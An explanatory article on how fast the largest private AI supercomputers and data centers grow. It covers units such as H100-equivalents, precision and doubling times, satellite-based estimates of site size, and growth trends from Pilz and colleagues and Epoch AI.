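# How fast private AI supercomputers grow and how long the largest stays on top

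## What an AI supercomputer is and how its growth is expressed

An AI supercomputer is a large group of AI chips on one campus that can support the training of large AI models. In 2019 the largest were government machines shared by scientists from many fields. Today the largest belong to companies, which use them to train commercial models and run those models for customers. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), which covers about 500 systems, found that companies' share of the computing power rose from about 40% in 2019 to about 80% in early 2025. A "private" system is one that a company owns, though outsiders can often rent time on it.

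A company cannot train a model that would keep its chips busy for decades, so the growth of these systems directly affects how large the next models can be. This raises three questions: how fast the largest private systems grow, how soon another system passes the largest, and how large a training run a system of a given size allows. Answering any of them requires a few units of measurement, and confusing two units can easily put an estimate off by a factor of two.

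### Chips, operations and precision

An AI model contains a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. Training means repeatedly running the model on data, measuring the error in its output, and adjusting the parameters to reduce that error. Almost all of this work is multiplication and addition on large tables of numbers. An AI chip is a processor with circuits dedicated to these operations and fast memory to keep the circuits supplied with data. Nvidia's H100 is the usual reference chip, but not every large owner depends on Nvidia. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI computing, notes that Google uses its own chips, called TPUs, and Amazon deploys its Trainium chips.

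FLOP/s stands for floating-point operations per second, where an operation is one addition or one multiplication. It measures computing speed, while FLOP without the "/s" measures an amount of work, such as the total number of operations in a training run.

The number of operations a chip can perform per second depends on number precision, which is how many bits it uses for each number. Pilz and colleagues compare lower precision to writing "$15 billion" instead of $15,228,349,053.84, which takes less space and is good enough for many purposes. An H100 performs about 1 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers and about twice as many on 8-bit numbers. Developers mostly used 32-bit numbers until the 2010s, moved to 16 bits late in that decade, and have more recently been moving to 8 bits. A performance figure without a stated precision is therefore ambiguous by at least a factor of two.

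Data sheets hold another factor of two. Nvidia's headline figure for the H100 at 8 bits is 3.958 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, but this assumes sparsity, a shortcut that lets the chip skip half of the numbers when they are zero. Epoch AI halves the figure in the *Methodology* of its data center database because, to its knowledge, most training runs for leading models use 8-bit numbers without the shortcut. That leaves 1.979 × 10¹⁵, and this number defines the H100-equivalent:

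H100-equivalents = peak 8-bit performance of the system ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

A system's peak performance is the advertised peak of one chip times the number of chips. Epoch AI gives 5.04 × 10²⁰ operations per second for one stage of OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. Dividing that by the H100's peak of 1.979 × 10¹⁵ gives about 254,700 H100-equivalents. H100-equivalents measure computing power, so the actual number of chips can be lower or higher. The Abilene site has far fewer chips because its newer Nvidia models are each worth about two and a half H100s. A site full of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which are weaker than H100s, has more chips than H100-equivalents.

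### Why one chip is not enough

The largest training run whose size Epoch AI listed in mid-2026 was for xAI's Grok 4 model, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. One H100 running at its full 8-bit speed would need (5 × 10²⁶) ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds, or roughly 8,000 years, to do this much computation. If 200,000 H100s shared the work evenly, it would take about two weeks. Real runs fall well short of peak speed. At 40% of peak, the average that Pilz and colleagues assume, the run would take a little over five weeks.

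Chips have to exchange data throughout a training run. Typically, each chip or group of chips processes a different slice of the data, and after every step they all combine their corrections to the parameters before starting the next. Large models do not fit into a single chip's memory, so chips also exchange intermediate results within a step. Slow connections leave expensive hardware idle. The network therefore matters almost as much as the chips, and a warehouse full of H100s is not necessarily an AI supercomputer.

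Outsiders can rarely inspect the network, though. Pilz and colleagues counted a system even when they could not confirm that its network was good enough for large-scale training, because the owner can upgrade it for about 10–20% of the system's cost. That seems a fair way to measure what a site could do, but it is less reliable for judging what the site is doing now.

### From a chip to a company's whole stock

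A cluster is a group of chips connected to work on one task. Some clusters do other kinds of scientific computing instead of AI, and some lack the network that heavy AI work requires. Epoch AI first published its data as "AI Supercomputers" and later renamed it "GPU clusters" because it covered more than the original title suggested. A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the type of chip Nvidia sells.

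An AI data center is one or more nearby buildings that house AI chips, which may form a single system or several largely separate ones. Epoch AI has replaced its cluster dataset with one on data centers, so figures up to early 2025 mostly describe clusters and newer ones describe whole sites. A single trend line through both would mix two different things.

A company can own far more chips than its largest supercomputer contains. Pilz and colleagues collected public claims and estimates for the end of 2024, which put Meta at 350,000 H100s and Microsoft between 475,000 and 855,000. Microsoft's range is wide because its purchases were inferred from its share of Nvidia's revenue. Both companies had far more chips than the 200,000 in Colossus, xAI's system in Memphis, Tennessee. Colossus was still the largest known system in March 2025 because supercomputers are ranked by the number of chips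 in one place. A ranking of the largest sites therefore leaves out most of the world's AI chips. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, 13 large US sites held about 2.5 million H100-equivalents when manufacturers had delivered roughly 15 million.

### Who owns a system and who uses it

In these rankings, a system's owner is whoever owns the chips. Epoch AI notes that the chip owner may not own or operate the buildings, and it records users separately. At Stargate Abilene, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. At New Carlisle, which has held the record several times, Epoch AI lists Amazon as the owner and Anthropic as the user.

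Several companies can also share a site. Colossus 2, the successor to Colossus, was the largest AI data center in the world in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Its chips belong to SpaceXAI, and Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* names four users: SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor and Reflection. Any one of them may not be able to use the whole site for a single model. How users divide a site is often secret, and sometimes their names are too. Of the 96 sites in one version of its database, Epoch AI could name a chip owner for 86 and a user for 71, and it labels each name "confident", "likely" or "speculative".

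SpaceXAI is the new name of xAI, which Musk merged into SpaceX, his rocket company, earlier in 2026. Epoch AI now lists both Colossus systems under SpaceXAI, while older sources list the same machines under xAI. The name may change again. *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive* (Chu, 2026) reported in October that Musk intends to call the company SpaceXSI, after President Trump had asked for the term "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Musk gave no date, according to *Elon Musk Says He Will Rename SpaceXAI To SpaceXSI* (2026), a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, and Epoch AI was still using SpaceXAI in late November.

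Epoch AI's table of past record holders evidently applies today's owners and users to every earlier date. It lists SpaceXAI as the owner of the first Colossus and Anthropic as its only user, even in the rows for September 2024 and February 2025, although Pilz and colleagues record that xAI trained Grok-3 there. The table is reliable on when a site reached a given size, but misleading on who used it at the time.

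### Summit and Colossus

Comparing Summit with Colossus shows how much the leading AI supercomputers have grown. Summit, a US government system at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, was built for research in many sciences and was the leading AI supercomputer at the start of 2019. Colossus led in March 2025. The figures come from Pilz and colleagues, except for Summit's performance, which needs a correction.

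| | Summit | Colossus | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 27,648 Nvidia V100 | 200,000 Nvidia H100 and H200 | 7.2 |
| Peak per chip, 16-bit | 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s | 1.0 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 7.9 |
| Peak of the system, 16-bit | 3.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | 2.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 57 |
| Power | 13 MW | 300 MW | 23 |
| Hardware cost, 2025 dollars | about $200 million | about $7 billion | 35 |

Pilz and colleagues correctly write that Colossus has over 50 times the performance of Summit, but in a footnote they put Summit at 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, which would make Colossus only about six times as fast. The exponent should be 18, because Summit has 27,648 chips and Nvidia advertises 125 trillion 16-bit operations per second for each, which adds up to 3.5 × 10¹⁸. Multiplying the number of chips by the peak performance per chip is worth doing for any published figure, since it quickly catches errors of this kind.

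More chips and better chips contributed almost equally to the 57-fold difference. The ratio also depends on precision. It rises to about 115 when each machine is compared at its best precision, because training with 8-bit numbers doubles the H100's speed but doesn't speed up the V100. The true cost ratio is probably smaller than 35, because Oak Ridge reportedly got its chips at close to half price and a commercial buyer in 2019 would have paid more for a machine like Summit.

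OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, took two weeks to train. Epoch AI calculates that Colossus could train it in under two hours.

### Growth factors and doubling times

Computing power tends to grow by a roughly constant multiple each year, so the natural way to express its growth is a growth factor: the number by which the quantity multiplies in one year. A system size S with growth factor g becomes S × gᵗ after t years. To find the doubling time, set gᵗ equal to 2 and solve for t, which gives ln 2 ÷ ln g in years. In months:

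doubling time = 12 × ln 2 ÷ ln g

For an annual growth factor of 2.5, the doubling time is ln 2 / ln 2.5 = 0.693 / 0.916 = 0.756 years, or 9.1 months. The table shows the same conversion for the four rates that matter most for these systems. Pilz and colleagues measured the lower three between 2019 and early 2025, and the highest corresponds to the doubling every seven months that Epoch AI found for the record since August 2024.

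| Growth factor | What grows at this rate | Doubling time | Multiple after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9x | leading government and university systems | 13 months | 25 |
| 2.5x | leading systems of all owners | 9 months | 98 |
| 2.7x | leading company systems | 8.4 months | 143 |
| 3.3x | record for a single data center | 7 months | 391 |

The last column shows why small differences in the growth factor matter. Increasing it from 2.5x to 2.7x shortens the doubling time by less than a month, but after five years the faster trend is almost 50% higher.

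Conversely, a doubling time of d months corresponds to an annual growth factor of g = 2^(12 ÷ d), so seven months gives 3.28. A doubling time rounded to seven months could be anything from 6.5 to 7.5 months, which corresponds to growth of 3.6x to 3.0x a year. Where a source gives both numbers, the growth factor is usually better for calculations.

Two mistakes come up with these conversions. The first is to read a factor of 2.5 as an increase of 250%, when it is an increase of 150%. The second is to treat growth within a year as linear. At 2.5x a year, linear growth would add 1.5 times the starting size in twelve months and so double it in eight, but growth compounds, so doubling takes about nine months.

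A growth factor calculated from only two systems can also mislead. Colossus has 57 times Summit's performance, so between January 2019 and March 2025 the leader's performance appears to have grown by 1.9x a year (the 6.2th root of 57). That is far below the 2.5x that Pilz and colleagues get from 57 leading systems. (The repeated 57 is a coincidence, as is the match between 1.9x and the rate for government and university systems.) The two-system rate is low because Summit was far ahead of its time. Pilz and colleagues found several machines from 2017 and 2018 well above the later trend, and they are not sure whether those really were the largest of their day or whether their data miss others.

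## Choosing what to count and estimating a system's size

Identifying the largest AI supercomputer requires deciding what counts as one system, whether to count planned chips, which owners to include and which quantity to rank by. Most of these choices can change which system comes first. Few owners publish the size of their systems, so outsiders usually have to estimate it.

### One campus or several

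Pilz and colleagues considered four boundaries for a system: a single building, a campus, a fixed distance such as two or five miles, and no limit, so that any chips able to train one model together would count. They chose the campus. A single-building rule would split systems whose fast network connects several buildings. A fixed distance requires exact locations, which they lacked for most systems, and having no limit requires network details that owners almost never publish. Under the campus rule, they dropped 36 entries that spanned, or might have spanned, several sites.

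Epoch AI draws a looser boundary in its data center database. It groups nearby buildings that share a hardware owner or operator, whether or not a network connects them. Its rule of thumb for "nearby" is less than 10 km.

The ranking of the largest systems can depend on whether nearby sites are counted together, as with Google's sites around Omaha, Nebraska. According to Epoch AI's estimates, in November 2024 the Omaha site had 65,000 H100-equivalents, Papillion had 80,000, and Council Bluffs, across the river in Iowa, had 38,000. Each ranked below xAI's Colossus, which had 100,000 at the time. Together they had 183,000, so a ranking by metropolitan area would have put Google well ahead of xAI. There is a case for counting that way, since Google DeepMind and OpenAI have both trained large models on chips in several campuses, as Pilz and colleagues note.

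Some analysts merge campuses. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* puts Google's clusters around Omaha, Nebraska, and Columbus, Ohio, in the top two places. It cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that the Columbus sites exceed 1 GW, of which only about 500 MW serves AI. Unlike Epoch AI's ranking, this one merges campuses and includes ordinary cloud computing.

### Operating or planned

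A large site opens in stages over months or years, so its size depends on the date. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gives both current and planned sizes as of 6 November. New Carlisle had the most current IT power, followed by Colossus 2 and Stargate Abilene. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin had the most planned IT power, at 2,263 MW, while New Carlisle ranked second and Colossus 2 fifth. OpenAI's Stargate site in New Mexico and Meta's Hyperion ranked between New Carlisle and Colossus 2, although neither had any operating chips in Epoch AI's estimates from June.

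Planned sizes also change far more than current ones. On 2 December 2026, Epoch AI raised its projection for Google's Cedar Rapids site from 670,000 to 2.48 million H100-equivalents (*AI data centers updates*). Pilz and colleagues left 113 planned systems out of their analysis for the period up to March 2025. Excluding planned systems is right for measuring past growth, but a forecast should include them, with their own dates and uncertainties.

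### Private, public or mixed

Pilz and colleagues call a system public if a government body or university owns it. They call it mixed if it has both public and private owners, or if it is a private project that got more than 25% of its funding from a government. They excluded mixed systems when comparing the growth of the private and public sectors.

Excluding public systems does not change which system ranks first today, because companies own all the largest sites. El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, the largest known public system in March 2025, had 22% of Colossus's performance. But in 2019, excluding public systems would have removed Summit, the overall leader. A study of private systems that begins in 2019 therefore starts from a much smaller machine, which raises its estimate of growth.

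### 16-bit or 8-bit

Pilz and colleagues ranked systems by 16-bit performance, which 92% of the systems in their analysis support. Using each system's best result at 32, 16 or 8 bits would have overrated machines from the early 2020s whose chips could handle 8-bit numbers when developers rarely trained with them. The choice hardly changes the ranking, since 57 systems entered the top ten by 16-bit performance during the study period and 59 did so by best performance.

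Precision matters more when the systems use very different chips. Pilz and colleagues put the combined performance of US systems in their data at 9.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s and that of Chinese systems at 1.9 × 10²⁰, a ratio of 4.8. They also give 850,000 and 110,000 H100-equivalents, a ratio of 7.7. The first pair is apparently 16-bit, while the second uses the lowest precision that each chip supports, and the Chinese chips seem to gain less from the switch. (Their text says "almost 9 times", which fits neither pair.)

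Epoch AI's data center database uses 8-bit performance throughout. This suits recent sites, but combining the database's figures with a 16-bit series requires converting one of them.

### Computing power or electrical power

In early November 2026, New Carlisle was the largest AI data center by IT power, and Colossus 2 was the largest by computing power. The table combines Epoch AI's figures from early November with its figures from the end of that month. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

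| Site | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | 1,037 | 818,000 | 789 |
| Colossus 2, until 27 November | 946 | 1,112,000 | 1,175 |
| Colossus 2, since 27 November | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 1,184 |
| Stargate Abilene | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,237 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | 636 | 769,000 | 1,209 |

New Carlisle ranked first by electrical power but third by computing power, behind Abilene and Colossus 2. Amazon fills it with its own Trainium chips, which deliver about a third less computing power per megawatt than the Nvidia chips at the other sites. Computing power per megawatt can differ much more than that. Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 170 MW and 81,000 H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's estimate, while Google's new site in Fort Wayne, Indiana, has 173 MW and 383,000 H100-equivalents.

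Epoch AI's timeline of Colossus 2 gives the site's size as 946 MW on 15 June 2026. Epoch AI kept that figure until 27 November, when it raised its estimate to 1,246 MW. Its change log lists the increase under revisions, not construction progress, so a growth calculation should not treat the extra 300 MW as one day's construction. Colossus 2 now leads on both measures. New Carlisle may never have led in power, depending on when SpaceXAI installed the additional chips.

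Earlier estimates change too. In June, Epoch AI estimated Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio at 760,000 H100-equivalents and counted it as the record holder for late May. By late November, it put Prometheus at only 536,000, before new construction raised the total to 770,000 on 30 November. Saving a dated copy of the data with any calculation is worthwhile.

"Power" can mean several things. IT power covers the computing hardware. To get the peak power of the whole facility, Epoch AI multiplies IT power by 1.2 for companies like Google and Amazon, or 1.4 for most others. New Carlisle's 1,037 MW of IT power becomes about 1,244 MW of facility power, which is almost exactly the IT power of Colossus 2, so comparing those two figures would make the sites look equal. Companies sometimes quote the power of the servers alone, which is lower than IT power. Average consumption is lower still, typically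 60–80% of capacity.

Computing power is the better measure for questions about training runs, because training compute is measured in operations. Electrical power is better for questions about grids, permits and construction, and outsiders can observe it more directly.

### Two datasets

Pilz and colleagues worked from public documents. They searched Google for terms such as "AI supercomputer" and "GPU cluster" in successive 12-day windows from January 2019 to March 2025. The searches returned more than 20,000 web pages, and they used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to extract system names and chip counts from them. This gave about 2,500 candidates, which they checked by hand. They added systems from existing lists and from Epoch AI's records of notable AI models, and two Chinese-language analysts searched for systems in China and Hong Kong.

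A system qualified if it had AI chips and, when it first became operational, at least 1% of the leading system's performance. This threshold rose as leading systems became more powerful, staying below 1,000 H100-equivalents until August 2024 and reaching 2,000 by March 2025. Pilz and colleagues removed planned systems, likely duplicates and other doubtful cases from the full dataset of 825 entries. They analyzed the remaining 470, of which 389 started operating in 2019 or later.

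The researchers estimate that they found 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. Coverage is uneven. The data include 20–37% of all H100s that Nvidia had made by the end of 2024, but less than 4% of Google's TPUs. They include 43% of Meta's reported chips and none of Apple's. Google uses most of its chips internally and has little reason to advertise them, so a large Google system could easily be missing from the top ten. Starting dates tend to be a few weeks to a few months late, because the researchers usually had to use the date of the first public report.

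Epoch AI starts with buildings instead of announcements when compiling its data center database. Modern AI data centers need so much cooling that the equipment sits outside or on the roof, where satellites can photograph it. Rows of diesel generators and an electrical substation help distinguish them from warehouses. For example, after The New York Times reported on Amazon data centers in Mississippi, Epoch AI searched satellite images of Madison County for freshly cleared land and recognized the buildings because they resembled those at an Amazon site in Indiana. Local permits add details such as the number and capacity of the generators, and company filings sometimes give chip counts.

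The database mostly covers sites that opened in 2024 or later and will have at least about 100 MW of IT power when complete, with a lower threshold outside the United States. At the end of March 2026, it covered 5.2 million of an estimated 20.2 million H100-equivalents worldwide, or 26%, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center*. By mid-September it covered 44% across 86 sites, and on 3 December it covered 46%. The 46% figure has a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79% because the world total is estimated from chip sales.

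Coverage nearly doubled in 2026, so the database's total grew partly because Epoch AI found more sites, and that growth is not a reliable measure of the world's. This affects the record for the largest system less, because a gigawatt site is hard to hide. Epoch AI believes it has most of the record holders since 2024. The main doubt is about sites that look ordinary from above, such as Amazon's standard data centers, which have no obvious fans outside but can each house tens of thousands of Trainium chips.

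### From chillers to H100-equivalents

Colossus 2 makes a good worked example because its owner later disclosed the number of chips. A satellite image from 8 September 2025 shows 121 air-cooled chillers, which are large outdoor cooling units with rows of fans. Epoch AI has fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, and this model predicts a unit's cooling capacity from features such as the number and size of its fans. The general formula is:

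IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead is slightly above 1 because the cooling system also removes heat from lights and power supplies. Epoch AI estimated that the 121 chillers could support 200 MW, or about 1.65 MW each. The calculation below treats the 200 MW as IT power.

The next step is to work out which chips the site uses. Where nobody has disclosed this, Epoch AI infers it from its estimates of which chips the company owns, assuming that a chip goes into service about three months after its sale. Here the answer is Nvidia's GB200, with a maximum power of 1,200 W per chip. The other server parts and the network also need power, and Epoch AI uses a combined factor of 1.74 for them:

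number of chips = 200 MW ÷ (1,200 W × 1.74) ≈ 96,000

Each of these chips performs about 5.0 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second, or 2.53 times as many as an H100. The site therefore had about 96,000 × 2.53 ≈ 242,000 H100-equivalents.

In 2026 SpaceX said in a stock market filing that the first cluster at the site had about 110,000 GB200 processors and 210 MW of "compute power". Epoch AI takes the 210 MW to mean server power and multiplies it by 1.14 to include other IT equipment.

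| | From the chillers | From the filing |
|---|---|---|
| IT power | 200 MW | 239 MW |
| Chips | 96,000 | 110,000 |
| H100-equivalents | 242,000 | 278,000 |

The estimate from the chillers alone is 13% below the one from the filing, which is close for a method that starts with a fan count. Choosing the wrong chip would have caused a larger error. If the analyst had assumed H100s, which use 700 W each, and applied the overhead factor of 2.03 that Pilz and colleagues use for them, the same 200 MW would have given 141,000 H100-equivalents, about half the true number.

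### How large the errors are

The cooling model has done well where Epoch AI could check it. One of Google's buildings in Omaha has seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each, for which the model predicts 210.5 MW of cooling. A permit lists the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute, which equals 211.7 MW at the standard conversion of 3 gallons per minute and 4,396 W per "ton" of cooling. In other comparisons, the model's results were between 77% and 118% of the reference value.

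Estimating power from cooling equipment fails when the analyst misidentifies the equipment. Epoch AI once estimated 1.5 GW for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, far too much for a building of that size, because it applied its cooling tower model to units that were actually air-cooled condensers. Using several independent sources helps catch such errors. For Stargate Abilene, Epoch AI compared six estimates of facility power per building, which ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and chose 147 MW.

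Epoch AI expects about 80% of its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For New Carlisle, that is a range of about 740 to 1,450 MW, so its 10% lead over Colossus 2 in early November was well within this uncertainty. For the record holders, Epoch AI puts the uncertainty at a factor of 1.3 for computing power and three months for dates. The smaller factor is plausible because more is disclosed about the largest sites, although the November revision to the Colossus 2 estimate slightly exceeded it.

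When the record doubles every seven months, it grows by a factor of 1.35 in three months, so a three-month error in a date distorts the results about as much as a typical error in size.

A comparison of two sites is affected by the errors in both estimates. If the errors are independent and each has a typical factor of 1.3, the typical factor for the ratio is 1.3 to the power of √2, or about 1.45. By the revised figures, Colossus 2 has 1.45 times the computing power of Abilene, so it is probably the largest, but the margin is too small to rule out that Abilene is larger. For comparisons of IT power, the same calculation with 1.4 gives a factor of 1.6. The errors may partly cancel when two sites use the same chips and cooling.

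### Why the Top500 list cannot serve

The Top500 has ranked the world's supercomputers since 1993, but entry is voluntary and companies gain little by taking part. The test occupies the whole machine and the engineers who run it, when both could be training models or serving customers, and publishing the result reveals information to competitors. Chinese owners stopped submitting systems in 2022, presumably to avoid attention from US authorities.

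The test, LINPACK, is also poorly suited to measuring AI performance. It measures how fast a machine solves a large set of linear equations with 64-bit numbers, whereas AI training uses 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. Pilz and colleagues compare Microsoft's Eagle, which contains H100s, with Japan's Fugaku, which has no GPUs or other chips built for low precision.

| | Eagle | Fugaku | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
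| LINPACK, 64-bit (FLOP/s) | 5.6 × 10¹⁷ | 4.4 × 10¹⁷ | 1.3 |
| Peak, 8-bit (FLOP/s) | 2.9 × 10¹⁹ | 4.3 × 10¹⁸ | 6.7 |

Eagle and Fugaku are close on the Top500's measure, but for AI, Eagle is equivalent to about 14,700 H100s and Fugaku to about 2,200. Performance at 64 bits was a fair guide to performance at 16 bits until AI chips gained special circuits for low precision.

The Top500 list still has some use as a source of data. Pilz and colleagues calculated the number of AI chips in many public systems by dividing the listed number of accelerator cores by the cores per chip. They also took power figures from the list, but multiplied them by 1.5 because it reports average power during the test, not peak power.

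### Common mistakes

News reports often count announced chips as if they were already running. In January 2026 xAI promoted Colossus 2 as a one-gigawatt site with 550,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the GB200, which would equal about 1.4 million H100s. According to 3dtested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* (2026), Epoch AI objected that the site had only about 350 MW of cooling, too little to run the chips at full power even in winter. Epoch AI's later timeline put the running system at 278,000 H100-equivalents that month, about a fifth of what the announcement implied. The cooling was installed ahead of the chips, so even estimates based on satellite images of it can be too high.

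The peak performance of the system and of the reference chip must be given at the same precision, because mixing precisions usually causes an error of a factor of two. For example, Colossus had a 16-bit peak of 2.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s in March 2025. Dividing this by the H100's 8-bit peak gives about 101,000 H100-equivalents for a machine with 200,000 H100-class chips.

Using a chip's sparse peak, which is double the one that applies to most training, has the opposite effect. With Nvidia's headline figure for the GB200, the first 110,000 chips at Colossus 2 would count as 556,000 H100-equivalents instead of 278,000. Misreading "GB200" can double the result again, because Nvidia uses the name for a unit with two GPUs, while industry sources usually mean one GPU. Making both mistakes in October 2025 would have given 1.1 million H100-equivalents, three times the record at the time. The power figure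 can be used to check which meaning applies. SpaceX's 210 MW divided by 110,000 is 1.9 kW each, which is right for one GPU with its share of the server and too little for two.

The size of a shared data center is only an upper limit on the system that any one tenant can use. Epoch AI warns that users can divide a site or run many jobs on it at once, so a data center with several tenants may not be one machine. OpenAI is the only listed user at Abilene, but several companies share Colossus 2. If one of them had half of Colossus 2, it would have about 740,000 H100-equivalents, less than OpenAI would have with all of Abilene.

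## Estimating growth from 2019 to early 2025

Pilz and colleagues estimated growth of 2.5x a year by fitting a trend line to the 16-bit performance of leading systems that started operating between January 2019 and March 2025. The record for the single largest system rose more slowly.

### Fitting the trend line

Growth by a constant factor appears as a straight line on a logarithmic scale. For a system with performance S that started operating t years after January 2019, the line is:

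ln S = a + b × t

A regression finds the intercept a and slope b of the line that minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances between the points and the line. The annual growth factor is e^b.

Pilz and colleagues began with the 389 confirmed or likely systems that started operating in this period and kept the 57 that ranked among the world's ten largest when they were switched on. Each system counts once, at its starting date, and all have equal weight regardless of rank. The fitted line has a slope of 0.93, which means growth by a factor of 2.54 a year. The 90% confidence interval for the growth factor is 2.35 to 2.74, which corresponds to a doubling time between 8.3 and 9.7 months. Epoch AI explains that the interval comes from the standard error of the slope, so it reflects how widely the 57 points scatter around the line but not the chance that important systems are missing.

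The size of the largest system can grow at a very different rate from the size of systems entering the top ten. The table shows the largest known systems that Pilz and colleagues list for the middle of each year from 2019 to 2024 and for March 2025.

| System | Years after January 2019 | 16-bit FLOP/s | ln (FLOP/s ÷ 10¹⁸) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summit | 0 | 3.46 × 10¹⁸ | 1.24 |
| Sunway OceanLight | 2.4 | 5.95 × 10¹⁸ | 1.78 |
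| Frontier | 3.4 | 1.44 × 10¹⁹ | 2.67 |
| Meta GenAI 2024a | 5.4 | 2.43 × 10¹⁹ | 3.19 |
| Colossus | 6.2 | 1.98 × 10²⁰ | 5.29 |

A line through these five points has a slope of 0.58, or growth of 1.8x a year. Without Colossus, the slope falls to 0.38, or 1.5x a year. The dates are rough, but one system can change a trend based on record holders alone much more than it can change a trend based on 57 systems.

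The main reason for the gap between 1.8x and 2.5x is again Summit's early lead. Summit started operating in 2018, so it is in the table but not in the regression. The 2.5x is a good estimate of how quickly the typical new top-ten system grew, but applying it to Summit in 2019 gives an estimate of the 2025 record that is about six times too high.

### More chips and better chips

A system's peak performance is the number of chips times the performance per chip, so their growth factors multiply. In the leading systems, both grew 1.6x a year, with 90% intervals of 1.5x to 1.8x for the number of chips and 1.5x to 1.7x for performance per chip. The product is 2.56x a year, close to the 2.54x from the main regression.

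The better chips came mostly from three Nvidia generations. The V100 provided more than 90% of the performance in the dataset from 2019 to 2021. The A100 was the most common chip by 2023, and the H100 passed 50% by July 2024. The 16-bit performance of AI chips in general improved by only 1.38x a year. Pilz and colleagues think the leading systems did better because their owners bought the best chips instead of average ones.

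That is probably not the whole explanation, because the H100 has 7.9 times the V100's performance, which over 6.2 years is only 1.4x a year. The fitted line can be steeper than that because the V100 dominated for the first two years and most of the improvement came later. Including OceanLight, a Chinese government system, also makes growth in the number of chips look slower and growth in performance per chip look faster, because it was the first system with more than 100,000 chips but each had less than half the performance of a V100. Pilz and colleagues weren't sure whether to count these as AI chips, since they mainly do the work of ordinary processors, so the even split between the two kinds of growth is less certain than the total.

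### Companies and governments

Leading company systems grew by 2.7x a year (90% interval 2.5x to 2.9x), while leading government and university systems grew by 1.9x (1.6x to 2.2x). The p-value for the difference is 0.022, meaning that if both groups had grown at the same rate, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 2% of the time.

Over six years, performance would grow 387-fold for a company system at 2.7x a year and 47-fold for a public system at 1.9x a year. If the two started out equal, the company system would end up with about eight times the performance. That ratio is quite uncertain because an error in either rate compounds. The published intervals imply standard errors of about 0.05 and 0.10 for the two slopes, and 0.11 for their difference, which gives a 90% interval of roughly 3 to 24 for the ratio.

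In March 2025, El Capitan had 22% of the performance of Colossus, so Colossus was about 4.5 times as large, rather than eight times. This fits the trends if leading public systems were nearly twice as large as leading company systems in 2019, and Pilz and colleagues found that public systems started out larger.

They also calculated separate trends for chips, cost and power. The table shows these trends for systems ranked by their best performance at 32, 16 or 8 bits.

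| Growth per year | Companies | Governments and universities |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.83x | 1.11x |
| Performance per chip | 1.65x | 1.75x |
| Hardware cost | 2.05x | 1.38x |
| Power | 2.16x | 1.31x |

Companies pulled ahead of the public sector by buying more chips. Performance per chip improved at least as fast in public systems, but the number of chips in those systems barely grew. The 90% interval for that growth runs from 0.89x to 1.38x, so there may have been none. For example, Oak Ridge's Summit had 27,648 chips, and its successor Frontier, which led in 2022, had about 38,000.

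The combined performance of all systems shows the same shift as the largest systems. Epoch AI added up the 16-bit performance of 427 systems and found that the company total grew by 2.7x a year and the public total by 1.8x. The companies' share rose from about 40% in 2019 to 80% in May 2025, with a 90% interval of 69% to 87%. Public owners had 9% and mixed public-private projects had 11%. The interval comes from bootstrapping, which here means recalculating the shares on 1,000 random resamples of the data.

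These growth rates and shares are consistent. If companies had 40% of total performance and public owners had 60% in January 2019, growth of 2.7x and 1.8x a year for 6.3 years would give companies 90% of the total. Epoch AI's shares for May 2025 also put companies at 90% when mixed projects are excluded.

Published figures for the public share vary. Pilz and colleagues say in the abstract of a workshop version that it fell from 60% to 20%, apparently counting mixed projects as public. The true public share is probably lower than any of these figures, because companies are less likely than public owners to disclose their systems.

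### Why companies pulled ahead

In 2019 the largest systems were mostly government research machines such as Summit and Sierra. Over the next two years, the releases of OpenAI's GPT-3 and GitHub's programming assistant, Copilot, made clear that AI models could be commercial products. Pilz and colleagues describe a cycle in which investment paid for larger systems, the systems produced better models, and the models attracted users and more investment. The regressions can't test this account, but it fits the timing and the much faster growth of company spending.

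Private and government systems differ most clearly in their budgets. Colossus's hardware cost an estimated $7 billion, while Frontier and El Capitan, the most expensive government systems, cost about $600 million each. (The dataset's web page, *AI Supercomputers* by Pilz, Rahman and colleagues (2025), gives $200 million for Frontier, which is probably a mix-up with Summit.) El Capitan has 22% of Colossus's performance for about 9% of the cost, so the US government seems to have got more computing power per dollar than xAI, though this compares a reported price with an estimated one.

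Company budgets have continued to grow since then. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023, less than the price of Frontier. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, it spent nearly $10 billion.

Companies also build more systems than governments. A government usually builds a few for research, while a large technology company may build dozens because it has to serve millions of users as well as train models. This helps explain the companies' share of total performance, but not why their largest systems grew so fast, since spreading chips over many sites leaves fewer for the largest one.

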